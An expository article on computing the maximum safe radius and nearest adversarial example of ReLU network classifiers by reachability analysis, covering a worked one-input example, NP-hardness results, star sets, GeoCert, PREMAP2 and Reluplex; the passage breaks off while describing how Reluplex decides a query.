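# Computing the maximum safe radius of a neural network's input, and the nearest adversarial example, by reachability analysis

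## What a maximum safe radius is, with a small example

The maximum safe radius of an input to a neural network classifier is the distance from that input to the nearest one that the network classifies differently, called the nearest adversarial example. A classifier sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, and the distance measures how much an input has to change, for instance how far its pixel values have to move. Any change smaller than the radius leaves the classification the same. The maximum safe radius is also called the critical epsilon, minimum adversarial distortion or decision boundary distance. One way to compute it is reachability analysis, which works out every output a network can give on a whole set of inputs, whereas ordinary testing works out one output at a time.

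An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network's answer changes. In an example from *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), a change of Euclidean distance 0.88, with each pixel value scaled from 0 to 1, makes a traffic-sign network answer "go left or straight" instead of "go right or straight". Programs called attacks search for such inputs, usually by following the gradient of the network's scores. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but if an attack fails, another may still succeed. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) points out that heuristic searches may find adversarial examples quickly but cannot establish that there are none.

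*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) lists several defences that later work broke, often with small changes to existing attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method published in 2016, was broken the same year. A proved radius, however, holds against every attack, including those not yet written, because it is a property of the network and the input. It also provides a baseline for evaluating attacks. For this purpose, researchers used the solver Reluplex to produce the first ground-truth adversarial examples (misclassified inputs with a proof that none lies closer to the original input, up to a stated tolerance), and the dataset UG100 compares attack results with exact distances.

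### Definitions

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and computes a score f_j(x) for each class j. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Let c be its answer on the original input x. The margin at any other input x′ is the score of c minus the best score among the rest:

g(x′) = f_c(x′) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x′)

While the margin is positive, the network still classifies the input as c. A negative margin means that another class scores higher than c, and a margin of zero is a tie, which counts here as misclassified. The class c is the network's own answer, which may be wrong. "Misclassified" in this literature often means only "classified differently from the original".

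The distance between two inputs can be measured in several ways. L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, L2 is Euclidean distance, L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and L0 is the number of coordinates that changed. The norm ball of radius r around x is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. For images, it usually means the part of that set in which every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The choice of distance determines which changes the ball allows. In an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, every pixel of a photograph can shift by up to a tenth of its range at once, while in an L0 ball of radius 1, one pixel value can change by any amount and the others must stay the same.

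A ball is safe if every input in it has a positive margin. The maximum safe radius is the radius at which balls around x stop being safe, and it equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the nearest input with margin zero or less is x\*, at distance d. A ball around x with radius less than d contains no such input, so it is safe, while any ball with radius d or more contains x\*. The maximum safe radius is therefore d, although the ball of radius d is itself unsafe.

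Counting ties as misclassified guarantees that x\* exists whenever some input is misclassified. A ReLU network (one built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z)) is continuous, so the inputs with margin zero or less form a closed set, and any non-empty closed set has a point nearest to x. If ties counted as correct, the misclassified inputs would come arbitrarily close to the boundary without any of them being the closest. Some networks have no adversarial example in the range of interest. Wu and colleagues search only up to a cut-off distance and, if they find none, set the radius to a value just above the cut-off. They also define the radius for one chosen wrong class at a time; the radius used here is the smallest over all wrong classes.

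### From a radius to a reachable set

The reachable set of a network on a ball is the set of all outputs it gives there. With the margin as the output, this set is an interval of numbers. The network is continuous and the ball is in one piece, so every value between the smallest and the largest margin occurs somewhere. Only the lower end matters for safety:

the ball of radius r is safe if and only if the smallest margin reachable from it is above zero.

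Ruan and colleagues prove a version of this for any set of inputs, with the sign reversed. They call the set safe if the largest amount by which any class's score exceeds that of c is at most zero, so a tie counts as safe. Their routine finds the ends of the interval to within a tolerance ε, and they bound the resulting error in the safety decision by 2ε. In real software, the comparison with zero is nearly always approximate in this way.

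Given a test for whether one ball is safe, binary search can find the maximum safe radius. A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same point, so the smallest margin can only fall or stay the same as r grows. Balls therefore change from safe to unsafe at a single radius. The search keeps one radius known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, and tests the radius halfway between them. If that radius is safe, it replaces the safe one; otherwise, it replaces the unsafe one.

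### A network with one input

The following network has one input and two ReLUs, and its margin is

g(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.1) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.2).

We can treat g as the score of the original class, with the other class's score fixed at zero. The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a single coordinate, the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from the original input all equal |x|.

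To the right of zero, only the first ReLU is on, and the margin falls by 2 for every unit of x until it reaches zero at x = 0.4. To the left, the margin rises from 0.8 to 1 at x = −0.1, then stays flat until x = −0.2 because both ReLUs are off. Beyond that, the second ReLU switches on, and the margin becomes 3 + 10x, which drops to zero at x = −0.3. The nearest adversarial example is therefore x = −0.3, and the maximum safe radius is 0.3.

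A gradient attack that starts at x = 0 misses the nearest adversarial example. The slope there is −2, so the attack moves right to lower the margin and stops at 0.4, where it finds an adversarial example. That distance is an attack upper bound, meaning that the maximum safe radius cannot be larger. But the bound is a third too high, and the attack cannot detect the steep drop on the left from the slope at 0. Practical attacks restart from random points to reduce the chance of such a miss. A start drawn uniformly from between −0.4 and 0.4 lands to the left of −0.2 one time in four, and ten starts would all miss that region about 6% of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding odds for a photograph with thousands of coordinates.

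Interval arithmetic comes at the radius from below. It replaces each number in the computation by a range that is sure to contain it, and carries the ranges through the network one operation at a time. Take the ball of radius 0.25:

- x lies in [−0.25, 0.25], so x + 0.1 lies in [−0.15, 0.35] and its ReLU in [0, 0.35].
- −x − 0.2 lies in [−0.45, 0.05], and its ReLU in [0, 0.05].
- The margin is at least 1 − 2·0.35 − 10·0.05 = −0.2.

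The lower bound of −0.2 is below zero, so it does not prove safety, even though the true smallest margin on this ball is 0.3. The bound is too low because the calculation assumes the worst case of each ReLU at once, although the first occurs at x = 0.25 and the second at x = −0.25. For any radius r of 0.2 or more, the same steps give a lower bound of 2.8 − 12r, which is positive only when r is below about 0.233, so this value is a certified lower bound on the maximum safe radius. The Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change per unit of change in the input, gives a cruder one. The steepest slope of g is 10, so a margin of 0.8 stays positive at any distance below 0.08.

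So the attack and the interval calculation together place the radius between 0.233 and 0.4, and neither can close the gap by itself. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given ball is safe. It is sound if it never declares a ball safe that contains an adversarial example. Interval arithmetic is sound, but treating an attack's failure as proof of safety is not. For example, on the ball of radius 0.35, the attack from x = 0 stops at the right-hand edge, where the margin is 0.1, and misses the adversarial example at x = −0.3.

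A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with either a proof of safety or a counterexample. The ball of radius 0.25 is safe, but plain interval arithmetic cannot prove it, so the method is incomplete. Cutting the ball into two pieces at zero tightens the bounds. On the piece from 0 to 0.25, the second ReLU is always off, and the lower bound becomes 0.3. On the piece from −0.25 to 0, the first ReLU contributes at most 0.1, and the lower bound is again 0.3. This cut gives the exact answer for this ball and raises the certified radius from 0.233 to 0.28. A second cut at −0.1 separates the regions where the two ReLUs are on, and the method can then prove that every radius below 0.3 is safe.

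### The binary search, step by step

The starting bracket is [0, 0.4]. Radius 0 is safe because the margin at x = 0 is positive, and we know from the attack that radius 0.4 is unsafe. Suppose we have a routine that returns the exact smallest margin on each ball.

| Radius tested | Smallest margin, and where | Result | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, at x = 0.2 | safe | [0.2, 0.4] |
| 0.3 | 0, at x = −0.3 | not safe | [0.2, 0.3] |
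| 0.25 | 0.3, at x = 0.25 | safe | [0.25, 0.3] |
| 0.275 | 0.25, at both ends | safe | [0.275, 0.3] |
| 0.2875 | 0.125, at x = −0.2875 | safe | [0.2875, 0.3] |

The second test hits the radius exactly, and after that only the lower end of the bracket moves. Each test halves the bracket, so its width after k tests is 0.4/2^k, and nine tests bring it under 0.001. At that point x = −0.3 is a ground-truth adversarial example in the usual sense, meaning a misclassified input together with a proof that no other lies closer than about 0.2992. The proven bound never reaches 0.3, however long the search runs, so such results come with a tolerance.

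The result depends on how precise the routine inside the loop is. If that routine used plain interval arithmetic, the search would prove 0.2 safe, fail at 0.3 and 0.25, succeed at 0.225 and converge to 0.233. The lower end of that bracket is still a certified bound. The upper end is only a radius at which the method was too imprecise to prove safety, so reporting it as the distance of an adversarial example would be a mistake.

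### How hard the problem is

When the input has one dimension, the maximum safe radius can be worked out by hand. For ReLU networks in general, Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L-infinity distance is NP-complete, and they extend the result to all other L-p distances with p above zero. Their proof builds on 2017 work by Katz and colleagues on linear properties of network outputs, and it assumes that inputs fit in a fixed number of bits, as digital images do.

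NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as some fixed power of the size of the problem. A computer can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but if inputs can be any numbers, the example might take too many digits to write down. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out this gap and instead uses a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the proof. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a suitable input is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. In the one-input network, the list "first off, second on" gives g = 3 + 10x, and so x = −0.3. Finding the right list is hard because N ReLUs have up to 2^N possible lists.

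"Complete" adds that the problem is as hard as any in NP. The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to hold, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a particularly clean translation. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them add 1/3 to the output for each literal that holds. The fourth subtracts the excess when more than one holds, so a satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. The paper also shows that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so fractional inputs can't give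 a larger maximum than true/false assignments do. With m clauses, the largest possible output is therefore m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not.

This is already a question about a safe radius, because the inputs between 0 and 1 form an L-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. Take m/3 minus the output as the margin. The margin is m/2 at the centre, and it falls to zero somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast exact test for adversarial examples would therefore give a fast test for satisfiability, and so for every other problem in NP.

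Marro and Lombardi note that the opposite task, proving that a ball contains no adversarial example, is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) finds the same for a group of L-infinity robustness questions. A single adversarial example is enough to disprove safety, but a proof of safety has to cover every input in the ball, and no known form of proof is always short.

Settling for an approximate radius does not escape the problem in general. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about ln n of the L1 radius for networks with n neurons. (P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and most researchers expect it to be smaller than NP.)

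None of this shows that the worst case must take exponential time. Papers that claimed it must usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced this hypothesis in 1999, and it held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c above zero. The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation, with a machine-checked proof, on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: 2 to the power of roughly n·log log n/√(log n), times a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

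As a result, several claims about verification are no longer supported. The 2018 work included a second, stronger version of its approximation result that assumed the hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used the hypothesis to argue that a known algorithm's dependence on input dimension and depth was close to the best possible. Fortnow stresses that the hypothesis's consequences may still be true, but these conclusions now need another argument. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems still unsolved.

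The algorithm will not make verifiers faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. It also applies to satisfiability with clauses of fixed length, not to NP problems in general. Translating a network into such clauses requires encoding its arithmetic bit by bit, which would probably add so many variables that the saving would be lost.

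NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to verify. Soltanalian analysed mathematically whether the hard cases depend on precisely aligned weights, which a little randomness would disrupt, by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^(−11) to every weight and bias. Under the standard assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way. In this theorem, an adversary can still choose the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

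## Exact reachable sets: following a region through the network piece by piece

Binary search needs only the smallest margin on each ball. Computing the whole reachable set exactly also shows which inputs produce which outputs. Exact methods can do this because the network is linear on any region of inputs where no ReLU switches on or off. They cut the ball into these linear regions and follow each one through the network separately.

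### Star sets

A program that does this needs a compact description of each piece. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use star sets. A star has a centre c, basis vectors v_1 to v_m, and linear constraints on the coefficients α_1 to α_m. It contains every point

x = c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_m·v_m

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. For an L-infinity ball of radius r around a photograph, the centre is the photograph, each pixel value has its own basis vector, and the constraints are −r ≤ α_i ≤ r. Any bounded convex region with flat faces (a polytope) is a star. An L2 ball has a curved surface, so a star with linear constraints can only approximate it.

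A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Applying it to a star gives another star, with centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wv_1 to Wv_m, and the same constraints. This step takes only a few matrix multiplications. Earlier exact methods based on polyhedra needed much more computation for it, and Tran and colleagues measured an average speed-up of more than 70 times over one of them.

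The program then processes the layer's ReLUs one at a time. For each one, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values of the ReLU's input over the star.

- If the smallest value is at least zero, the ReLU is on everywhere and the star does not change.
- If the largest value is at most zero, the ReLU is off everywhere, and the program sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
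- If the range includes both signs, the program makes two copies of the star. One gets the extra constraint that the ReLU's input is at least zero. The other gets the opposite constraint, and its coordinate becomes zero.

A ReLU therefore splits a star into at most two pieces, each with one more constraint than before.

### The one-input network on a ball of radius 0.35

For the earlier one-input network on the ball from −0.35 to 0.35, the input star has centre 0, a single basis vector 1, and the constraint −0.35 ≤ α ≤ 0.35, so α equals x. The first layer computes x + 0.1 and −x − 0.2, which turns the star into one with centre (0.1, −0.2), basis vector (1, −1) and the same constraint.

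The first ReLU's input, 0.1 + α, changes sign at α = −0.1, so the star splits there. The right-hand piece keeps its centre and basis vector. In the left-hand piece, the first coordinate becomes zero, which gives centre (0, −0.2) and basis vector (0, −1). The second ReLU's input is −0.2 − α. On the right-hand piece this is never above −0.1, so the ReLU is off and no split occurs. The left-hand piece splits again at α = −0.2. That makes three pieces instead of the possible four, because no input turns both ReLUs on. The last layer then gives the margin on each piece:

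| Inputs | ReLUs that are on | Margin | Margins reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.35, −0.2] | second | 3 + 10x | [−0.5, 1] |
| [−0.2, −0.1] | neither | 1 | 1 |
| [−0.1, 0.35] | first | 0.8 − 2x | [0.1, 1] |

The reachable set is the union of these ranges, [−0.5, 1], so the ball is unsafe. To find the unsafe inputs, we add the constraint that the margin is at most zero to each piece. On the first piece, this means 3 + 10α ≤ 0, or α ≤ −0.3. No α satisfies the constraint on the other two. Each value of α still represents the same input as in the original star, so substituting the remaining values into that star gives exactly the unsafe inputs, [−0.35, −0.3].

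An exact reachable set therefore gives every adversarial example in the ball, including the nearest one. On the ball of radius 0.4, the same steps give the interval [−0.4, −0.3] and the isolated point 0.4, which is where the gradient attack stopped. The nearest adversarial example is the point in the unsafe pieces closest to the original input. Finding it takes one linear program per piece for L1 or L-infinity distance, or one quadratic program per piece for L2, provided the starting region contains the ball of interest. No binary search is needed if an attack has already found a radius at which the ball is unsafe.

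Tran and colleagues did this for one of the ACAS Xu networks, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They deliberately chose a property that the network violates. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which contained unsafe outputs. Once they had computed it, they constructed the full set of unsafe inputs in under a second. Random simulation can often find a single counterexample just as quickly, but it can't determine the boundary of the unsafe inputs.

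### How much smaller the over-approximated radii are

Many verifiers avoid splitting by carrying a single over-approximation through the network, which is a set that contains all the true outputs and usually some impossible ones. A common choice is the zonotope, a star whose coefficients range independently over [−1, 1]. Its bounds are quick to compute because the largest value of a coordinate is its value at the centre plus the sum of its absolute values in the basis vectors.

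A zonotope can't represent the bend in a ReLU's graph exactly, so the method encloses the graph in a parallelogram. On the ball of radius 0.35, the first ReLU's input ranges from −0.25 to 0.45. The parallelogram then includes outputs as low as −0.16, although a ReLU's output is never negative. Tran and colleagues' own over-approximate method uses the smallest triangle around the graph, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where z is the ReLU's input, y is its output, and l and u are the input's lower and upper bounds. A related method, DeepPoly, which they call the abstract-domain approach, uses the same upper edge but only one lower edge.

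On the one-input network, all three shapes give the exact radius of 0.3, while plain interval arithmetic gives only 0.233. The shapes keep track of both ReLUs' dependence on the same x. In addition, the margin only subtracts ReLU outputs, so only the upper edge matters, and all three shapes share it. In deeper networks, the lower edges matter too, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Tran and colleagues compared the methods on five classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits. For one image of the digit 1, they searched for the largest L-infinity radius that each method could prove safe, limiting the exact method to one hour.

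| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Star with triangles | Exact star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.00248 | 0.00255 | 0.00269 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0046 | 0.0051 | 0.0055 | timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | timed out |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | timed out |

Tran and colleagues call all of these maximum robustness values, but only the exact column gives the maximum safe radius, to a search tolerance of 0.00001. The others are certified lower bounds. On the one network that allows a comparison, the zonotope certifies 69% of the true radius, DeepPoly 71% and the star with triangles 75%. For the other four networks, these results don't show how far the bounds fall below the true radius. One image is also very little evidence, and the zonotope and DeepPoly figures come from Tran and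 colleagues' own reimplementations.

The difference between the shapes was larger on ACAS Xu. Of 17 safety properties that the exact method proved, the star with triangles proved 16, DeepPoly proved six, and the zonotope proved five. The zonotope took about a tenth of a second or less per property, the star with triangles usually took about six seconds, and the exact method took between six seconds and 25 minutes on 90 processor cores.

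### Finding the whole unsafe region, and repairing it

If only the unsafe inputs matter, following every safe piece to the end is unnecessary. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by combining exact and over-approximate sets. Before a piece enters a layer, the program over-approximates the set of outputs the rest of the network could produce from it. If this set contains no unsafe output, the program discards the piece. Otherwise it computes the layer exactly and repeats the check on each resulting piece. This never loses an adversarial example, because the over-approximation contains every output the piece can produce. The program also follows one piece to the end before starting the next, so it holds few pieces in memory at once.

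Some methods describe a piece by its corners instead of by a star. Each corner of an output piece corresponds to a corner of its linear region in the input space, so tracing back is immediate, and comparing the corners gives the largest value of a coordinate without a linear program. This works well when there are few inputs. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but one with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 2^784.

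The program retrains unsafe networks. The network is linear on each unsafe piece, so the worst violation on that piece lies at a corner. The program pairs every corner of every unsafe piece with the nearest safe output and adds these pairs to the training data. After each round of training, it recomputes the unsafe region, stopping when the region is empty and the network is accurate enough. The final computation proves that the retrained network is safe. Ordinary adversarial training also adds misclassified inputs to the training data, but it doesn't provide such a proof.

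Yang and colleagues trained 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each and found that 11 violated at least one of three safety properties. The method repaired all 11, nine of them within three rounds and about a minute. Accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points. They also repaired three controllers for a simulated rocket landing, five times each, and succeeded all 15 times. On these controllers, discarding safe pieces early made the reachability analysis 4.7 times faster on average and cut memory use by about two thirds. It barely changed the speed on the collision-avoidance networks, where the analysis was already quick. Repairing a rocket controller to satisfy one property sometimes made it violate the other, so the program had to recheck both after every round.

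### GeoCert: growing outward from the input

The methods described so far start from a ball of fixed size. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduces GeoCert, an algorithm that starts from the input itself and searches outward, one linear region at a time, until it reaches the decision boundary. This gives the maximum safe radius directly, for L2 as well as L1 and L-infinity distance.

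The GeoCert paper proves that a ReLU network's linear regions fit together face to face, like tiles whose edges always match, and its algorithm relies on this. Crossing a face therefore leads into exactly one neighbouring region and, except for unusual coincidences among the weights, switches exactly one ReLU. GeoCert keeps a list of faces ordered by their distance from the original input, starting with the faces of the region that contains the input. At each step, it removes the closest face from the list. If this face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the maximum safe radius. If not, GeoCert crosses it and adds the faces of the region on the other side.

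On the one-input network, the search starts in the region where only the first ReLU is on. This region has a face at x = −0.1, a distance of 0.1 from the input, and meets the decision boundary at x = 0.4.

1. GeoCert crosses the face at −0.1 and finds another at −0.2.
2. It crosses that face and finds the decision boundary at −0.3.
3. The closest face on the list is now the boundary at −0.3, so the search ends with a radius of 0.3.

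The search never has to check whether 0.4 is the nearest adversarial example, because that point stays further down the list. Removing each face also gives a certified lower bound on the maximum safe radius, so we can stop the search at any time and still have a bound. After the first step, we know that every input closer than 0.1 is safe, and after the second, every input closer than 0.2.

A Lipschitz bound L improves these intermediate results, because an input with margin g must be at least g/L away from the decision boundary. GeoCert can add g/L to each face's distance when it orders the list, using the smallest such value if there are several wrong classes. In the example, L is 10, so the search starts with a proved radius of 0.08 and raises it to 0.2 at the first face, where the margin is 1. The search still finds the exact answer, but it spends less time in directions where the boundary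 must be far away.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using 128 images per network. The average L-infinity radius was 0.191 for a network with 70 ReLUs and 0.187 for one with 40. Fast-Lip, a quick method that uses only a Lipschitz bound, proved radii of 0.136 and 0.132. GeoCert took 1.3 and 4.0 seconds per image. Mixed-integer programming, a competing exact method that writes the whole problem as one optimisation with yes-or-no variables, found the same radii in 0.9 and 0.7 seconds. For L2 distance, GeoCert took 4.8 and 21.9 seconds, and mixed-integer programming was also faster.

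GeoCert's nearest adversarial examples were also 31.6% closer on average, in L2 distance, than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known gradient method. The attack therefore overestimated the minimum distance by about 46%.

In a further test, on a network with 60 ReLUs, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then GeoCert had proved a larger radius than the mixed-integer method on all five images that Jordan and colleagues list, such as 2.251 against 2.0 on one image. But they tested the mixed-integer method only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported 2.2 even if it could prove it. GeoCert's advantage over Fast-Lip, which proved 1.782 on the same image, is clearer. Networks with 70 ReLUs had taken only seconds earlier, but they had been trained with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, which probably left fewer ReLUs that switch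 near an image.

### How quickly the pieces multiply

The main objection to exact sets is that N ReLUs can cut a ball into as many as 2^N pieces. GeoCert has the same difficulty because, when it orders faces by distance alone, it has to visit every linear region that the safe ball touches. In practice the number of pieces is far smaller than 2^N. The ACAS Xu network above, with 300 ReLUs, produced 421 stars. But that network has only five inputs, and Tran and colleagues' exact method timed out on an image classifier with 250 neurons.

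Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted the pieces (output sets) as the ball grew. They used a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only one pixel could change, so the ball had three dimensions, one for each colour channel, compared with 3,072 if every pixel could change. The number of output sets rose from 42,931 at radius 0.02 to 766,849 at 0.06 and 2,722,864 at 0.10, and the running time rose from 49 seconds to 49 minutes.

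Even so, the exact method was worth its cost on these one-pixel balls. They ran it on 100 images, with a limit of one hour for each, alongside several over-approximate verifiers:

| Radius | Exact: safe | Exact: unsafe | Exact: timed out | Best over-approximation: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 83 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 87 | 8 | 0 |

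At the smallest radius, over-approximation was almost as good. At 0.10 it could not prove a single image safe, although at least 13 were.

The usual way to limit the number of stars is to split at some ReLUs and over-approximate the rest. Over-approximating a ReLU with a triangle adds one variable and three constraints to a star instead of doubling the number of stars. As with interval arithmetic, the search then gives a certified lower bound on the radius instead of its exact value.

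Yang and colleagues also offer a fast mode that underestimates the reachable set. It keeps both pieces of a split only at the ReLUs that affect the output most, and discards one piece at the others. With 1% of the ReLUs selected, the computation at radius 0.10 shrinks to 143 sets and five seconds. The network can produce every output in those sets, so the mode can find real adversarial examples, and their distances are upper bounds on the maximum safe radius. It can't prove that a ball is safe, because adversarial examples may lie in the discarded pieces.

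### Hybrid zonotopes and recurrent networks

All the pieces can also be represented together in one formula. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this for recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from one time step to the next. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations constrain the coefficients. Each ReLU that is on for some inputs and off for others needs one of these two-valued coefficients. With N such coefficients, a single hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2^N pieces, while its description grows only in proportion to N.

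Checking whether the set contains an unsafe output may still take exponential time, because a solver has to find suitable values for the two-valued coefficients, which is a mixed-integer program. But the representation avoids having to list every piece before checking any of them.

In their closed loop, one network models a physical system, another controls it, and each step's output is the next step's input. The method computes the set of all pairs (x_1, x_t) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x_1 to a chosen set and taking the corresponding values of x_t gives the forward reachable set. Restricting x_t to an unsafe set and taking the corresponding values of x_1 gives the backward reachable set, which consists of every starting state that becomes unsafe at step t. This is the same operation as tracing the unsafe margins back to [−0.35, −0.3], applied across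 multiple time steps.

Zhang and Xu let the user cap the number of two-valued coefficients. The program scores each undecided ReLU by the area of its triangle and treats only the highest-scoring ones exactly. Raising the cap never makes the computed set larger, and once the cap reaches the number of undecided ReLUs, the set is exact. The score does not account for how strongly a ReLU affects the output. On the one-input network at radius 0.35, the areas are about 0.056 for the first ReLU and 0.041 for the second, so a cap of one would treat only the first exactly, even though the output layer multiplies the second by 10 and the first by only 2.

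Their main demonstration is a small system of two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with four units models the carts, and another with eight controls them. By the fifth time step there are nine undecided ReLUs, so a cap of nine gives exact sets, while a cap of two gives visibly larger ones. The sets are exact only for the two networks, because the first network only approximates the carts' motion.

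### Approximating the unsafe inputs from both sides

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to those outputs. *PREMAP* (2024) defines it within a box of allowed inputs and computes either an under-approximation, which lies inside the true preimage, or an over-approximation, which contains it. The true preimage of the outputs with margin zero or less is the set of all adversarial examples in the box. The distance from the original input to an over-approximation of this set is therefore a certified lower bound on the maximum safe radius, and the distance to an under-approximation is an upper bound.

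Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, note that exact preimages are intractable for inputs with many dimensions. Their program, PREMAP2, bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input, then splits at a ReLU and bounds each part again. The one-input network on [−0.35, 0.35] shows why the splits matter. One valid upper bound on the margin is 3 + 10x, which is at most zero on [−0.35, −0.3], so the under-approximation is already exact. The lower bound is about −0.2 + 0.86x, which is at most zero on [−0.35, 0.233]. This over-approximation includes the original input, so it gives no positive lower bound on the radius. One split at the second ReLU fixes this. To the left of −0.2, the first ReLU is off and the margin is exactly 3 + 10x, while to the right the margin is at least 0.1. The over-approximation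 shrinks to [−0.35, −0.3], and both bounds on the radius are now 0.3.

This only works if the program accounts for how the split at one ReLU also limits the inputs, and through them the other ReLU. In PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues added a step that carries the new constraint backwards through the earlier layers. They also changed how the program chooses where to split. The original PREMAP prioritised ReLUs that divide a random sample of inputs evenly. In their tests, the approximation improved faster when the program chose ReLUs by estimating how much error their linear bounds pass on to the output. Together, the changes made the program at least ten times faster on control tasks with few inputs. On 32×32-pixel images where an attacker can repaint a patch of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, the program finished about three times as many non-trivial cases within the ten-minute limit.

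PREMAP2, however, is designed to estimate what proportion of inputs meet a requirement, not to find the nearest adversarial example. It therefore tries to match the volume of the preimage, and by default it stops refining an under-approximation once it covers 90% of that volume. The missing 10% could include the part closest to the original input. The 90% is also an estimate, because PREMAP2 calculates volumes by random sampling, but the proof that the under-approximation lies inside the preimage does not depend on the sample.

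## Reluplex: the first ground-truth adversarial examples

Reluplex is a solver that decides whether a given ball contains an adversarial example, and returns one if it does. It does not compute reachable sets. In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran it on a series of balls around each image to find the nearest adversarial example. These were the first ground-truth adversarial examples, and the paper used the distances to them to measure the quality of one attack and one defence.

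At the time, the usual way to test a defence was to attack it, and the results were often misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making the network's gradients useless to attackers, which other attacks could get around. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although the developers had tried to adapt their own test attacks to each defence. If a defence only makes adversarial examples harder to find, the distance to the nearest one stays the same, so computing that distance exactly shows that the network is no more robust.

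Carlini and colleagues introduced the term "ground truth" for these examples. They later renamed their paper *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2018), but the original term stayed in use. The surveys *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) both call the method the "ground-truth attack", and the second describes it as the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness.

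### How Reluplex decides a query

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. Apart from the ReLUs, everything in a query about a ReLU network is linear. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first it ignores the connection between them. It keeps a current value for every variable and corrects these values step by step:

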